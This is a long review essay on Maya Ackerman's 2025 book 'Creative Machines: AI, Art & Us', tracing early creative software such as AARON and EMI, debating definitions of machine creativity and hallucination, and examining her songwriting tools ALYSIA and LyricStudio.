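# Maya Ackerman's book "Creative Machines: AI, Art, and Us" (2025)

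## The book, the history it tells and how it was received

*Creative Machines: AI, Art & Us* is a book for general readers about software that makes music, pictures and text. Its author, Maya Ackerman, is a computer scientist at Santa Clara University in California, a singer and pianist, and the chief executive of WaveAI, a company that sells songwriting software. Wiley published the 224-page hardcover on 14 October 2025. Ackerman argues that machines can be creative, that they have been creative for decades, and that the people who build them should aim to make users more creative rather than replace them.

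Such software is now called generative AI, meaning AI systems that produce text, images, music or other content. The best-known kind is the large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. It is a neural network that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict the next word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Ackerman works in an older and much smaller field, computational creativity, whose researchers build and study software that behaves in ways people would call creative. According to Science News' *Artificial intelligence challenges what it means to be creative*, the field took formal shape in the late 1990s. It covers programs that create on their own, interactive tools for human creators, and mathematical models of how people create.

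Ackerman divides her fourteen chapters into two parts. The eight chapters of "What Are Creative Machines?" begin with a machine painter, move through creativity in people and in nature, and end with the techniques and companies behind today's systems. The six chapters of "Vision for the Future" cover bias, the design of creative software, jobs, copyright and the limits of AI. The history fills chapters 1, 6, 7 and 8, about 45 pages, and much of the argument depends on it. If machines were already making good art in the 1980s, the companies that now dominate the field did not invent it and have no special claim to decide what it is for.

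### The author

Ackerman wrote her doctorate, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, on the foundations of cluster analysis, which sorts data into groups of similar items when nobody has labelled the groups in advance. She switched to creative AI in 2015. In SuperDataScience's *Creative Machines*, a podcast interview of November 2025, she recalled that the head of her department was not pleased, since it was "not what I was hired for". Chapter 1 opens with a week in 2015 at an information theory workshop in San Diego, which she attended reluctantly and where she first met one of the pioneers of machine art. The chapter's title, "AARON the Machine Painter", suggests that this was Harold Cohen.

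Her other motive was music. She began playing the piano at eight, stopped at twelve when her family emigrated to Canada without the instrument, and returned to music at 27 with singing lessons and then opera. She had been trained to perform other people's pieces and found she couldn't write songs of her own. Her first research project in the area was a prototype, programmed by her husband David, that took a line of lyrics and proposed different ways to sing it. WaveAI grew out of that work and launched in late 2017 with a team of three. Its third product, a lyric-writing aid called LyricStudio, was the one that succeeded. Ackerman therefore has a commercial interest in the kind of tool she recommends. She also includes her company in the history, opening the chapter on how industry took up creative AI with a section called "Launching WaveAI".

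### From AARON to OpenAI

Harold Cohen was an established British painter who had represented his country at the 1966 Venice Biennale. According to Science News, he first encountered a computer in 1968 and hoped it might help him understand how people see a face in a few scribbles. Five years later he had created AARON, a drawing program. Cohen wrote down, as rules, what people who draw know without thinking, such as how a line closes into a shape or how an arm joins a shoulder. AARON applied these rules, rather than learning from pictures, and left some choices to chance, so Cohen could not predict the result.

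AARON's abilities grew as Cohen extended the program. The philosopher Margaret Boden (1996), a leading writer on creativity and computers, described its progress in *Artificial Genius*, an article in the magazine Discover. At the Tate Gallery in 1983, AARON produced drawing after drawing with a robotic hand, while Cohen added the colour himself. By 1995, at the Computer Museum in Boston, it was painting whole pictures once Cohen had set up the equipment. Cohen remained more sceptical than many of the visitors. In a remark quoted by Right Click Save, he doubted that a program could ever contain enough of an artist's own criteria.

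David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, turned to computers in 1981 because he had composer's block. He gave his program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI), a set of scores by one composer. The program cut them into short fragments, recorded each fragment's role in its phrase, and searched for musical patterns that recurred across works and so marked the composer's style. It then joined fragments into a new piece, choosing each to follow the last much as it might have in the originals. The output was a score for musicians to play, in the style of a composer such as Bach or Vivaldi, and listeners often could not tell it from the composer's own work.

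Storytelling came next. Chapter 6 has a section called "A Warrior, a Jaguar Knight, and an AI", and the jaguar knight is a stock character of MEXICA, a program that the Mexican computer scientist Rafael Pérez y Pérez developed in the 1990s to write short tales about the Mexicas, usually known as the Aztecs. It represents the state of a story as a set of emotional ties and tensions, such as the princess's love for the knight and a threat to the knight's life. In one phase, the program searches a memory of earlier stories for a similar state and borrows an action that followed it. In another, it checks the draft, adds whatever an action needs to make sense, and compares the plot with older ones to see whether it is too familiar. The two phases alternate until the story is done. Pérez y Pérez modelled this on how human writers seem to work, writing in bursts and rereading in between.

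The same chapter closes with "The AI That Said 'No'". The program is very probably The Painting Fool, which the British computer scientist Simon Colton spent much of the 2000s working on. An early version analysed news articles for tone and keywords, then assembled matching collages from photographs on Flickr. A later one painted portraits of live sitters. Smithsonian Magazine's *These Abstract Portraits Were Painted By An Artificial Intelligence Program* describes a Paris gallery where visitors found a laptop and an empty chair, and anyone who sat down could have a portrait in a style that suited the program's "mood". When the mood was bad enough, the program refused to paint. The mood was a calculated value, and Colton had written the rule that triggered the refusal. He wanted people to take the software seriously as an artist, which meant it had to be able to turn a sitter away.

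In chapter 7 Ackerman describes the underlying techniques under five headings. An expert system applies rules that a specialist has spelled out. AARON, which makes art, is related to the programs that Johnson (1984), in *The State of the Art*, found in use in medical diagnosis and geological exploration. A Markov chain picks each item according to how often it follows the one before. If G comes after C in 40 per cent of cases in a set of tunes, a program that has just written C has a 40 per cent chance of writing G next. Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson used such probabilities, along with rules of counterpoint, for a computer-composed string quartet in 1957.

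A genetic algorithm makes a batch of candidates, keeps the best, and mixes or mutates them to produce the next batch. *Evolutionary Computing* explains a well-known example by the biologist Richard Dawkins, in which nine "genes", each with a value from −9 to +9, fix the shape of a treelike drawing. That allows about 323 billion drawings, and the user explores them by choosing which ones have offspring. An artificial neural network consists of simple units with adjustable connections. Training adjusts these connections until the network predicts its examples well, after which it can generate new material one predicted piece at a time. Attention, the newest of the five, sets how much each earlier word or note counts towards the next. It scores all of them for relevance, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and blends the information in those proportions, so a name in the first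 line can still affect the fiftieth.

Ackerman introduces industry in chapter 8. She told SuperDataScience that companies became involved about ten years ago, and named Google's Deep Dream and IBM's Chef Watson as the projects that drew press attention. Deep Dream used a neural network that recognised objects to alter a picture, strengthening whatever the network faintly detected until dogs' faces and eyes appeared in the clouds. Chef Watson analysed 9,000 recipes to propose new dishes. After Google, Ackerman discusses Microsoft, then Stability AI, which released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and its investors. She ends with OpenAI, in a section titled "Bigger Is Better".

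### What the companies added

At the start of chapter 1, Ackerman writes, "It wasn't OpenAI or Google Brain that first discovered" this territory. In her telling, Microsoft, Google and IBM arrived only after quieter people, many of them respected artists, had risked their reputations to show what was there. She is largely right about the dates, since AARON and EMI precede Deep Dream by more than thirty years. But A. Michael Noll was making computer art in the early 1960s as an employee of Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, and showed it in a New York gallery in 1965, before Cohen had used a computer. Noll otherwise resembles her pioneers, so the division between pioneers and companies is less clear than she suggests.

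Ackerman's account of what the companies then contributed is only partly convincing. She told SuperDataScience that the recent leap is "size and money", and that OpenAI persuaded Microsoft to pay for a bigger artificial brain and for the marketing, while the ideas were already there. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, did have 175 billion adjustable connections, compared with 1.5 billion in GPT-2 a year earlier, and the design had barely changed. But the larger model could often pick up a new task from a few examples in the request, which the smaller one mostly could not, so the extra size gave it a new ability as well as better prose. Ackerman's supporting comparison, that human brains are clever because they are big, is also loose, since an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a person's.

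Some of the ideas came from industry. Academic researchers introduced attention for machine translation in 2014, and in 2017 a team at Google built the transformer, a network design that relies almost entirely on attention. Today's large language models descend from it.

Music is the best place to test the claim, since it is Ackerman's own field. EMI wrote scores, whereas current systems such as Suno and Udio produce finished recordings, including the vocals. Ackerman concedes that this is a "really, really meaningful step forward", though not as large as the public believes, and dates the earliest compelling results to 2022. The difference in scale supports the public's view. A three-minute song might need two thousand notes in a score, but at CD quality it takes nearly eight million numbers for each channel, which must capture the words, the breath and the sound of the room. Cope's method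 of rejoining bits of notation offers no way to generate these. Company laboratories did much of the early work, so in music the companies supplied methods as well as money. DeepMind's WaveNet (2016) predicted sound one sample at a time. OpenAI's Jukebox (2020) compressed recordings into much shorter strings of codes, learned to predict the codes, and converted its predictions back into songs with singing.

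Breadth may be the larger difference. AARON could not compose music, EMI could not draw, and Cohen had to write more rules for each new subject. Someone who has never written code can now ask a single model, in ordinary language, for a sonnet, a logo or a chord progression. Ackerman could fairly answer that scale explains this as well, but then the phrase "size and money" understates how much scale contributes.

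Colton's *From Computational Creativity to Creative AI and Back Again*, in Interalia Magazine, looks at the Creative AI movement, a community of practitioners who build generative tools for artists and consumers. Colton wrote that the movement did not grow out of the earlier field of computational creativity, although one might have expected it to, and that "somewhat of a schism" has developed. His account fits poorly with Ackerman's division of the field into humane pioneers and heedless latecomers, because he found that the newcomers were strongly committed to software that enhances people's own creativity, while many of them rejected the idea that a program should be creative by itself.

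Wiley exaggerates when it advertises a "hidden history". Boden wrote about AARON for a popular magazine in 1996, and Arthur I. Miller's 2019 book on the subject, *The Artist in the Machine*, has chapters on both Pérez y Pérez and Colton. But most people who met generative AI through ChatGPT had never heard of any of this, and a short, friendly account is worth having for them.

### Reception

Ackerman's book has received almost no independent criticism. Newspapers and scholarly journals appear not to have reviewed it, although its subject was not obscure. David Hajdu's *The Uncanny Muse*, a history of art and machines from the trade publisher W. W. Norton, was reviewed in The American Scholar (*The Creator's Code*) and Publishers Weekly (*The Uncanny Muse*). Most opinions of Ackerman's book come from people with a reason to be kind or from small numbers of readers.

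The endorsements are the least informative evidence of the book's reception. Ackerman prints three on her website, from the television producer Hannah Geller, the audio engineer Daniel Rowland, and Matei Zaharia, a Berkeley professor and chief technology officer of the data company Databricks. Zaharia praises the book's attention to how people use AI tools in creative work. getAbstract, which sells summaries of business books, has no such tie to Ackerman. It rates the book 8, labels it "Controversial", "Eye Opening" and "Hot Topic", and recommends it partly for its advice to developers on tools that keep users coming back.

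The few readers who have rated the book on Goodreads mostly liked it. In February 2026, the site's page for Maya Ackerman showed an average of 4.67 out of 5 from twelve ratings. A month later, the page for *Creative Machines* had seventeen ratings, averaging about 4.4, with twelve of five stars, two of four, one of three and two of two. One of the enthusiastic reviews dates from five weeks before publication. Reviewers' opinions of the history differed according to what they already knew. One who had read a fair amount about AI learned about Cohen and Cope for the first time and called this the first book to make clear how the technology works. Another wrote, "I didn't learn anything new in this book", and planned only to try some music software it mentions.

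Public discussion of the book took place mostly on podcasts. Within ten days of publication, Ackerman had appeared on AI-Curious' *The Complicated Intersection of AI and Creativity, w/ Dr. Maya Ackerman* (2025) and on *Can Machines Be Truly Creative?* (2025), from the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. The host of AI and You called the book "full of emotion, vulnerability, and poetry". Ackerman was promoting the book in these conversations, so they are more useful as a record of her views than as an assessment of them. Jon Krohn of SuperDataScience said he had learned of the book from Ackerman's husband, an earlier guest. Krohn was astonished to hear that a program had produced Bach-style music in the 1980s, and asked whether it had produced the notes or the sound. Ackerman answered that it was only ever the notes, which shows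 the limit of the early systems more clearly than anything in the book's publicity.

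## What creativity is and whether machines have it

Whether EMI's notes made it creative depends on what the word means. Ackerman's case for saying yes has five steps:

1. People should judge creativity by what it produces.
2. A creative product is new and valuable.
3. Nothing about being new and valuable requires a human maker.
4. Some machines make things that are new and valuable.
5. Therefore some machines are creative.

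Ackerman's definition of creativity is conventional. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026), a review of the philosophical dispute over AI, starts from what researchers call the "standard definition", which requires a creative thing to be original and effective. According to getAbstract's summary, Ackerman excludes slight variations on existing works and counts anything useful, enjoyable or moving as valuable.

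Ackerman takes the third step in chapter 5, where she attacks the belief that humans are the pinnacle of creativity. She points out that other living things also show altruism, use tools and solve problems, and that some make art. In her SuperDataScience interview, she said that people who insist on being the only creative species swing between two mistakes, expecting machines to replace every artist and denying that machines create anything. The argument from nature only partly supports the case for machine creativity. A bird is alive and wants a mate, so its creativity doesn't show that a program is creative, but it does remove one reason for ruling that out in advance. When Garcia (2015), in *Algorithmic Music*, asked Cope whether computers were creative, he said "a million times yes", and added that creativity is simple, while consciousness and intelligence are hard.

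### Luck, birds and deadlines

Ackerman's example of something that fails the definition is random ingredients put in an oven. She argues that nobody has invented a groundbreaking recipe that way, because value implies that somebody made the thing on purpose. Usually the dish would be inedible, and the definition would exclude it anyway. But if it came out delicious, it would be new and valuable, and the only reason left to exclude it would be the cook's lack of purpose, which is a fact about the process. Pearson and colleagues discuss a similar case from the philosopher Berys Gaut, in which somebody walking through a studio knocks paints onto a canvas and the spill happens to make a beautiful and original picture. Neither Gaut nor most people would call that person creative.

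Ackerman argued on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that evolution is creative. Its products are certainly new and, to the organisms that have them, valuable, but natural selection has no purposes. If value requires purpose, then evolution isn't creative and EMI probably isn't either, but if it doesn't, the lucky cook counts as creative too.

Ackerman would do better to drop purpose and deal with luck directly, and Pearson and colleagues show how. They treat creativity as the ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and not at random. This excludes the cook and the paint-spiller, who couldn't repeat their results, but includes evolution and EMI, the program with which Cope produced 5,000 chorales in the style of Bach. The change also closes a gap between Ackerman's fourth and fifth steps, since one good product is weak evidence about whatever made it.

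Her bowerbirds raise a different difficulty, which is whether their work is new. They gather colourful stones, shells, flowers and even rubbish into arrangements that attract mates, so the arrangements clearly have value, at least to the birds. But bowerbirds have built such displays for a very long time, and it is unclear in what sense another one is new. Boden distinguished work that is new to its maker from work that is new in history. Colton and Wiggins (2012) start from this distinction in *Computational Creativity*, an introduction to the field that draws mostly on their own work. The display can count as new to the bird, as a child's first rhyme is new to the child, but readers who hear that a machine is creative may well expect its work to be new in history.

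The last case is a human composer who has twelve hours to write a commissioned soundtrack. Ackerman told SuperDataScience that the composer will finish the job whether or not they feel anything. She also mentioned a photographer friend who makes up the stories behind his pictures because galleries demand stories. These examples show that a creative work needn't come from sincere emotion, but they show less about judgement. The hurried composer still knows what the client wants, throws away weak ideas and decides when the music is finished.

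### The Discrimination Test

The Discrimination Test is a standard way to make people judge the product alone. Researchers show people an unlabeled mixture of machine-made and human-made works and ask them to identify which are which. People who can't tell them apart have found nothing in the works themselves that would justify praising one kind and dismissing the other.

The best-known example, which Ackerman recounts in the book, took place at the University of Oregon in October 1997. Steve Larson, who taught music theory there, competed with EMI to write in the style of Bach. His wife, the pianist Winifred Kerner, performed one piece each by Larson, EMI and Bach. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter presided. The audience decided that Larson's piece was the computer's and that EMI's was genuine Bach. The journalist George Johnson covered the contest for The New York Times, and two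 mailing-list posts preserve his report: Sullivan (1997), in *Music*, and *Silicon Bach* (1998). Larson told Johnson he found it "very disconcerting" that a program could dupe people.

Johnson gave no vote count, and a single contest with three pieces proves little about listeners in general. Ackerman's summary, that people had to decide which was Bach and which was the machine "and they couldn't", is too strong. In *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter describes running a similar vote at many of his lectures, where about two thirds of the audience usually identified the real Bach. When 27 people chose among three pieces at one of Cope's own talks, ten picked Bach, ten picked the program's piece and seven picked a human imitator's, which is close to what guessing would produce.

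At the Eastman School of Music, nearly all the composition and theory faculty mistook an EMI mazurka for Chopin and the real Chopin for the computer's work. The length of the excerpt mattered more than the listener's expertise. Hofstadter told Johnson that three seconds of EMI sounded like Bach to him, but that twenty or thirty seconds did not make sense, like random lines from a Keats sonnet. The pianist Linda Burman-Hall, who performed EMI's Mozart concerto, found the program weaker with less predictable composers such as Beethoven.

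Ackerman adds that people loved EMI's music until they heard that a machine had made it, "and then suddenly they could tell all along". The claim comes from Cope, EMI's inventor, who liked to play the pieces to people who did not know their origin. They described how the music made them feel and speculated about what the composer had meant. When he told them its origin, they denied that they had been moved. His account is easy to believe, but it is a recollection, not experimental evidence.

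What it proves about prejudice is less obvious. A listener who was moved by a piece and later denies it is wrong, but one who stops calling the piece creative may have a good reason. In *Creative products and creative processes*, the philosopher Amy Kind points out that people stop calling a supposed sculpture creative when they learn that wind and rain carved it, and nobody accuses them of bias. Knowing that a machine was involved can also make people admire a work more. Colton and Wiggins mention anecdotal evidence that players think more highly of the board games invented by a program called Ludi because a program invented them.

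Ackerman has reservations about the test because it rewards imitation and can fail a machine that makes something no person would have made. She thinks machines can be creative in their own way, and she doesn't want AI to copy living artists. Colton and Wiggins likewise complain that blind comparisons encourage programmers to produce pastiche. This reservation weakens her favourite example, EMI, which invented a new sequence of notes in a style more than two centuries old. That is close to the slight variations her definition excludes. Ludi is better evidence for the fourth step because it invented a board game that people have paid for, and nobody had to mistake the game for someone else's work.

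### What the product leaves out

Jordanous (2016), in *Four PPPPerspectives on computational creativity in theory and in practice*, argues that considering product and process is still not enough. She adopts four perspectives from research on human creativity, which Mel Rhodes drew from 40 definitions of creativity in 1961. They are the producer, the process, the product and the "press", meaning the surroundings that influence the producer and receive the work. Jordanous allows that the producer may include the programmers and users as well as the program.

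The fourth perspective is the hardest for Ackerman to leave out, because "new" and "valuable" already depend on it. EMI's invention was a sensation in 1997, but the same notes would have been a competent exercise in Bach's day. Even a judge who looks only at the product has to consider the audience and the period.

People look beyond the product when they judge creativity. *Is AI truly creative?*, from the Finnish computing institute HIIT, describes an experiment in which participants rated drawings first as finished pictures, then with a video of the lines appearing, and finally while watching the robot draw them. The ratings rose as people saw more, which supports Jordanous's account as a description of how people judge. The result also supports Ackerman's distrust of such judgements, because the robot was reproducing drawings that the researchers had commissioned from an artist, and watching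 it work gave participants no reason to think it creative.

Colton and Wiggins define their field as the study of systems that show "behaviours that unbiased observers would deem to be creative". The observers judge what the software does as well as what it makes. The definition deliberately leaves out value, because a program might invent its own standards of value. Colton and Wiggins would also rather tell audiences that a computer made the work than hide the fact. The word "unbiased" causes a problem, however. An observer who knows that EMI worked by reassembling fragments of old scores, and therefore denies that it was creative, might be biased or just well informed. Colton and Wiggins can't say which until they explain which facts about the process should count.

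Cohen thought a program needed more than good results to be creative. In a 1976 essay that Right Click Save quotes, he conceded that AARON was "extremely creative" if only results mattered, and that its productivity left him "hopelessly outclassed". But AARON only worked within rules he had designed. Although each drawing was unique, none changed the program's picture of the world, so the thousandth bore a family resemblance to the first. In 1999 he specified that a program's creativity is limited by its ability to modify its own criteria, the reasons behind its rules, and that being able to rewrite its code is not enough.

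Colton and Wiggins describe a small step in that direction. The Painting Fool had been evolving city skylines out of hundreds of rectangles, keeping the arrangements that scored best under a rule that a person had written. The researchers then had a second program, HR, invent ten scoring rules. Under one of them, the best score required so many buildings in the centre that the software piled them on top of each other, which no real city does and nobody had planned. HR had supplied a new rule, if a crude one, but it was the researchers who decided that new rules were needed and gave HR the concepts to build them from. Cohen's son Paul, the computer scientist who wrote the Right Click Save article, knows of no program that meets his father's standard. He notes that programs now write and test other programs, but people still guide the art-making ones by programming, prompting or voting.

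Ackerman replies to objections of this kind that product and process should be judged separately, and that critics of the process should admit that this is what they are criticising. This is sound advice, since AARON's drawings are not made worse by the fact that the reasons for them were in Cohen's head. But it doesn't answer Cohen, who had already separated the two and given the machine full marks for product. He reserved the word "creative" for changing one's mind about what is worth making, whereas Ackerman uses it for making new and valuable things. In her sense, machines have been creative for decades, even when lucky results are excluded. That conclusion is substantial, but more modest than the one many readers will take from the title *Creative Machines*.

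### Hallucination and imagination

Ackerman also argues that hallucination is the mechanism of creativity in both machines and people. Engineers use the term when a language model invents a court case or a book, and they treat it as a defect. "We hallucinate all the time," she told SuperDataScience, because each of us mistakes a personal version of reality for the real thing. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Dream & Hallucinate?*, an episode of Hello Future with Kevin Cirilli, she compared image and music generators to the dreaming brain. She also argues that machines have not beaten us, because people on certain psychedelics produce more amazing images than any generator, and produce them faster. This is an odd argument for her to make, since she has told us to judge creativity by its products and nobody else can see those images.

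The comparison with perception is related to the work of the neuroscientist Anil Seth. In a passage read on The Creative Process, he describes the brain as sitting in the dark of the skull, where it receives only unlabelled electrical signals and has to guess what caused them. Seth calls the result a "controlled hallucination" because the brain generates a picture of the world and signals from the senses keep correcting it. The philosopher Evan Thompson, in *Reality is not a controlled hallucination*, thinks this is bad philosophy, because if reality is a hallucination, the theory must be part of it too.

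Even if Seth is right that perception is a "controlled hallucination", his view doesn't fully support Ackerman's argument. Evidence controls ordinary perception in a way that it doesn't control a vision of a dead relative at the foot of the bed. Seth also objects to applying the term "hallucination" to language models, arguing in his January 2026 essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that it implicitly credits them with experience. Nielsen (2026) quotes this passage with approval on his blog.

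Two invented titles show that Ackerman is using one word for two things. Oliver Bown, in *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, asked GPT-4 to complete the title of a real 2004 paper that begins "Development and the". GPT-4 produced "Development and the Baldwin Effect: Evolution by Any Other Name?", but the second half was made up. Berry Billingsley and Ted Selker, in Communications of the ACM's *GenAI-Assisted Fantasies*, asked ChatGPT for writing sceptical of geoengineering. Its suggestions included works that somebody ought to write, among them a feminist critique called "The Hubris of the Stratosphere". Both titles were plausible inventions, and a model could have produced them in the same way. The first was false because it was presented as fact, whereas the second was presented as an idea, which Billingsley and Selker would call a fantasy.

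Bown, who studies creative software at the University of New South Wales, agrees with Ackerman about how the models work. He suggests that everything GPT produces is a hallucination, since the model predicts plausible text and does not check it against the world. But he rejects the inference that creativity inevitably brings mistakes, because people can be creative without getting their facts wrong. He argues that creative work combines generating possibilities with evaluating them, and that a person can let ideas run freely without mistaking them for the truth. As an example of generation without evaluation, he cites a supermarket's recipe app that proposed an "aromatic water mix" whose ingredients would have produced chlorine gas. Bown was writing about GPT-4, before models routinely searched the web and ran their own code, but those additions fit his account because they are forms of checking.

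Some experimental evidence links loose association with error. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) examines models that reason about images in steps. False content appeared about five times as often in steps the researchers labelled as divergent thinking, which means producing varied and unlikely ideas, as in ordinary steps. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), Schapiro, Park and colleagues took six language models and strengthened the connections that mattered for creative requests but not for plain ones. Human raters (720 across the whole study) found the altered models' ideas more original and surprising, but their suggested uses for everyday objects less useful. The researchers also report evidence that divergent thinking and factual reasoning cannot be separated in a model's connections.

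Reducing a model's hallucinations doesn't necessarily make it less creative, even though hallucination and creativity share machinery. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested three techniques for reducing hallucination on programming problems and stories, expecting them to reduce creativity. For the programs, they counted how many of a model's methods were missing from about thirty human solutions to the same problem. For the stories, they measured how varied the wording was.

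| Technique | How it works | Effect on novelty or variety |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of verification | The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises | Mostly higher, by up to 12.5 per cent |
| Contrasting layers | Software subtracts the predictions of an early layer of the network from those of the last | Mostly lower, by up to 8 per cent |
| Retrieval | Software adds relevant documents to the request | No consistent change (programs only) |

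The effects are small, the measures are rough, and code and stories contain few facts to get wrong. But the technique that helped is the one closest to Bown's description of creative work, in which a generator keeps examining its own output.

Ackerman's claim therefore holds for the wide sense of the word. People and models both create by producing things that nothing in front of them dictates, and a system that could only repeat existing material would never write a new song. The claim fails for the usual sense, and two systems from her own history are counterexamples. EMI's keyboard pieces and AARON's drawings are creative, but they contain no statements that could be false.

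## Humble creative machines and collaboration with people

Ackerman's ideal is the humble creative machine, a creative system designed to develop the user's creativity rather than display its own. Two chapters of the book are about it. Cassion, Ackerman and Jordanous (2021) introduced the idea in *The Humble Creative Machine*, a short conference paper.

In the psychologist Erik Erikson's account of human development, young people separate from their parents to form their own identity, and later turn to looking after others. Cassion and colleagues think computational creativity has reached a similar point. Its researchers spent years trying to make programs more independent, and Colton and Wiggins took care to distinguish such systems from tools like Photoshop. Now that the programs are more capable, they can go back to helping people. The paper compares this to an academic career, in which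 a doctoral student relies on a supervisor, becomes an independent researcher, and eventually takes on students and lets them have the spotlight.

The analogy explains the idea but gives little reason to accept it. People usually become parents or supervisors because they want to, whereas a program helps others only if somebody builds it to. The paper's stronger idea is to separate the creative engine, which produces the material, from the role in which designers present it, so the same engine could work alone or in support. A program that can write a whole melody could deliver the finished tune, or wait until a composer is stuck and offer two bars. "Humble" therefore describes a design decision, much as The Painting Fool's bad moods did, and a machine can have a more powerful engine without being less humble.

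### Four requirements and a spectrum

In the book, a humble creative machine is flexible, supportive, creative in its own right and easy to use. The 2021 paper describes four matching criteria more specifically. A flexible system can vary how much work it does and how sophisticated its suggestions are, so a poetry program capable of elaborate metaphors could offer a beginner plainer ones. A creative system must produce ideas that are new to it, in Boden's sense, and preferably new to its user. Ease of use matters because a clumsy interface gets in the way of learning.

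Being supportive is the hardest requirement to meet. The system should reduce its help as the user improves, until the user no longer needs it. It can do this by detecting the improvement or by letting the user turn the help down. This distinguishes humble machines from what Kate Compton and Michael Mateas call casual creators, programs that make creating easy and pleasant by doing most of the work. Cassion and colleagues describe the two goals as "in some sense opposites", because a casual creator may leave its users happy but dependent and no more capable than before.

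Chapter 10 closes with a section called "The Co-Creative Spectrum". A co-creative system and a person make a work together, each responding to the other. The spectrum is very probably the range that the paper describes under flexibility, from software that does everything to an ordinary tool that leaves everything to the person. Beginners might start by choosing among complete suggestions, then edit them, and finally write their own lines and ask for help only when stuck.

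### How ALYSIA sets a line to music

The songwriting program ALYSIA, which Ackerman built with her husband, David Loker, is one example of how people and machines can share creative work. *Algorithmic Songwriting with ALYSIA* (Ackerman and Loker, 2016) describes how it works. One of the first songs the couple made with it begins "everywhere I look I find you looking back". The line has eleven syllables, so ALYSIA has to produce eleven notes. For each syllable, it records facts about the words, such as the syllable's place in its word and how rare the word is, and about the music so far, including the key, the position in the bar and the previous five notes. One model uses this information to predict the note's length, and a second predicts its pitch as a step of the scale.

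Both models are random forests, which are large collections of decision trees. Each tree uses a series of questions about the recorded facts (is this a strong beat? was the last note short?) to make a prediction. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the data, so the trees make different mistakes, and the share of trees that predict an answer is used as its probability.

ALYSIA doesn't always choose the most likely note. Suppose the forest gives a short note a probability of 60 per cent and a long one 40 per cent. If the program draws once at random, it writes the long note 40 per cent of the time. If it draws four times and keeps the most common result, with ties going to the more likely note, it writes the long note about 18 per cent of the time. The user controls how adventurous the melodies are by setting the number of draws. Ackerman and Loker used one draw for their first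 song and had to correct the rhythm by hand. For the next two, they used four draws for rhythm and two for pitch.

Repeating the process produces many tunes for the same words. Ackerman and Loker usually asked for 15 to 30 per line, kept between three and ten, and built the song around the best of them. They looked for melodies that suited the meaning, such as one that placed "went wrong" low in the scale. *Everywhere*, the song with the eleven-syllable opening, took them about two hours.

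Ackerman and Loker trained the models on three quarters of the notes in 24 pop songs and tested them on the rest. The models predicted 86.79 per cent of the note lengths correctly and 72.28 per cent of the pitches. Judging from the counts in the paper, always guessing the most common answer would have scored about 48 per cent on lengths and 24 per cent on pitches, so the models had learned a good deal. But the test was lenient, because the test notes came from the same songs as the training notes and pop songs repeat themselves. Predicting the notes of old songs also doesn't show that a program can help somebody write a good new one. The only evidence for that was informal opinion, including Ackerman and Loker's own, and they were still planning studies with users.

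### An aria and three songs of mourning

Chapter 11 describes people whom such machines have helped. One is James Morgan, a conceptual artist who wanted to write an Italian aria but played no instrument and spoke no Italian. Ackerman's team trained a version of ALYSIA on 25 Puccini arias and called it Roboccini. Ackerman, Morgan and Cassion (2021) describe the collaboration in *Co-Creative Conceptual Art*. Morgan gave the program translated lyrics and sifted through the melodies it returned. He could ask for more like one he had chosen, or for a phrase that continued an earlier one. After a couple of months he had *Arido Taurajo*, in which a minotaur-like character from the video game World of Warcraft flies home to her family.

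Morgan had once written a musical with human musicians. He gave them the words, waited a few weeks and received a finished piece, which was efficient but not very satisfying. With Roboccini, he had to choose and adjust the phrases himself, and he began to learn to read music along the way. The story supports Ackerman's case because Morgan learned from the work the program left to him, but it is one man's account, in a paper he co-wrote.

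It is also unclear how much of the composing Morgan did. Ackerman and colleagues call the piece the first aria composed by a non-musician, but Streaming Museum's credits name him as director, lyricist and collaborator and attribute the melody to Roboccini. If a humble machine is meant to leave the spotlight to its human partner, Morgan should presumably have received the credit.

The chapter's last section, "Mourning and the Machine", very probably concerns a study by Cheatley, Ackerman and colleagues (2020), *Co-Creative Songwriting for Bereavement Support*. They asked three bereaved people to each write a song about their loss with a later version of ALYSIA, which suggested lyrics as well as melodies and could sing the result. The participants wrote their songs with a researcher present and were interviewed afterwards. A 28-year-old woman said the work had brought back good memories of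 her grandmother and left her feeling better. A 57-year-old woman found it sad to put her feelings about her mother into words, but less sad to hear the song. A 56-year-old man who had lost his spouse said the suggested lyrics made him notice thoughts he hadn't realised he was having.

A study of three people with no comparison group can't establish that the program relieves grief, and Ackerman's company was already distributing it as an app. Two participants thought the researcher's presence had made the exercise less helpful. The study also complicates the co-creative spectrum, because experience doesn't always make people rely on the machine less. The man was the only participant who played instruments and had written songs before, yet he took all his lyrics from ALYSIA.

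### LyricStudio and ChatGPT

LyricStudio, WaveAI's first success, helps users only with the words of a song, whereas the ALYSIA app led them through the whole song, from the backing track to the vocals. Most of the screen is a box to write in. A language model that WaveAI built for lyrics suggests lines beside it, based on the user's topics and style, and the user can take, change or ignore them. A companion product, MelodyStudio, suggests chords and melodies. Ackerman told SuperDataScience that some people rely on it for every line, while others take one riff and write the rest themselves.

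Other research suggests why people might prefer the smaller kind of help. In *AMUSE*, a study of a tool that turns pictures, text or recordings into chord progressions, Kim, Lee and Donahue (2025) interviewed eight hobbyist songwriters who already used an AI assistant. Several valued short suggestions that they could edit, and one said that generating an entire track "takes the joy of songwriting from me". In *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity*, which covers 62 papers on artistic work, Singh, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) similarly found that systems that gave users a lot of control produced more satisfaction, trust and sense of ownership. These findings support Ackerman's advice to designers well as a description of what people who want to create enjoy.

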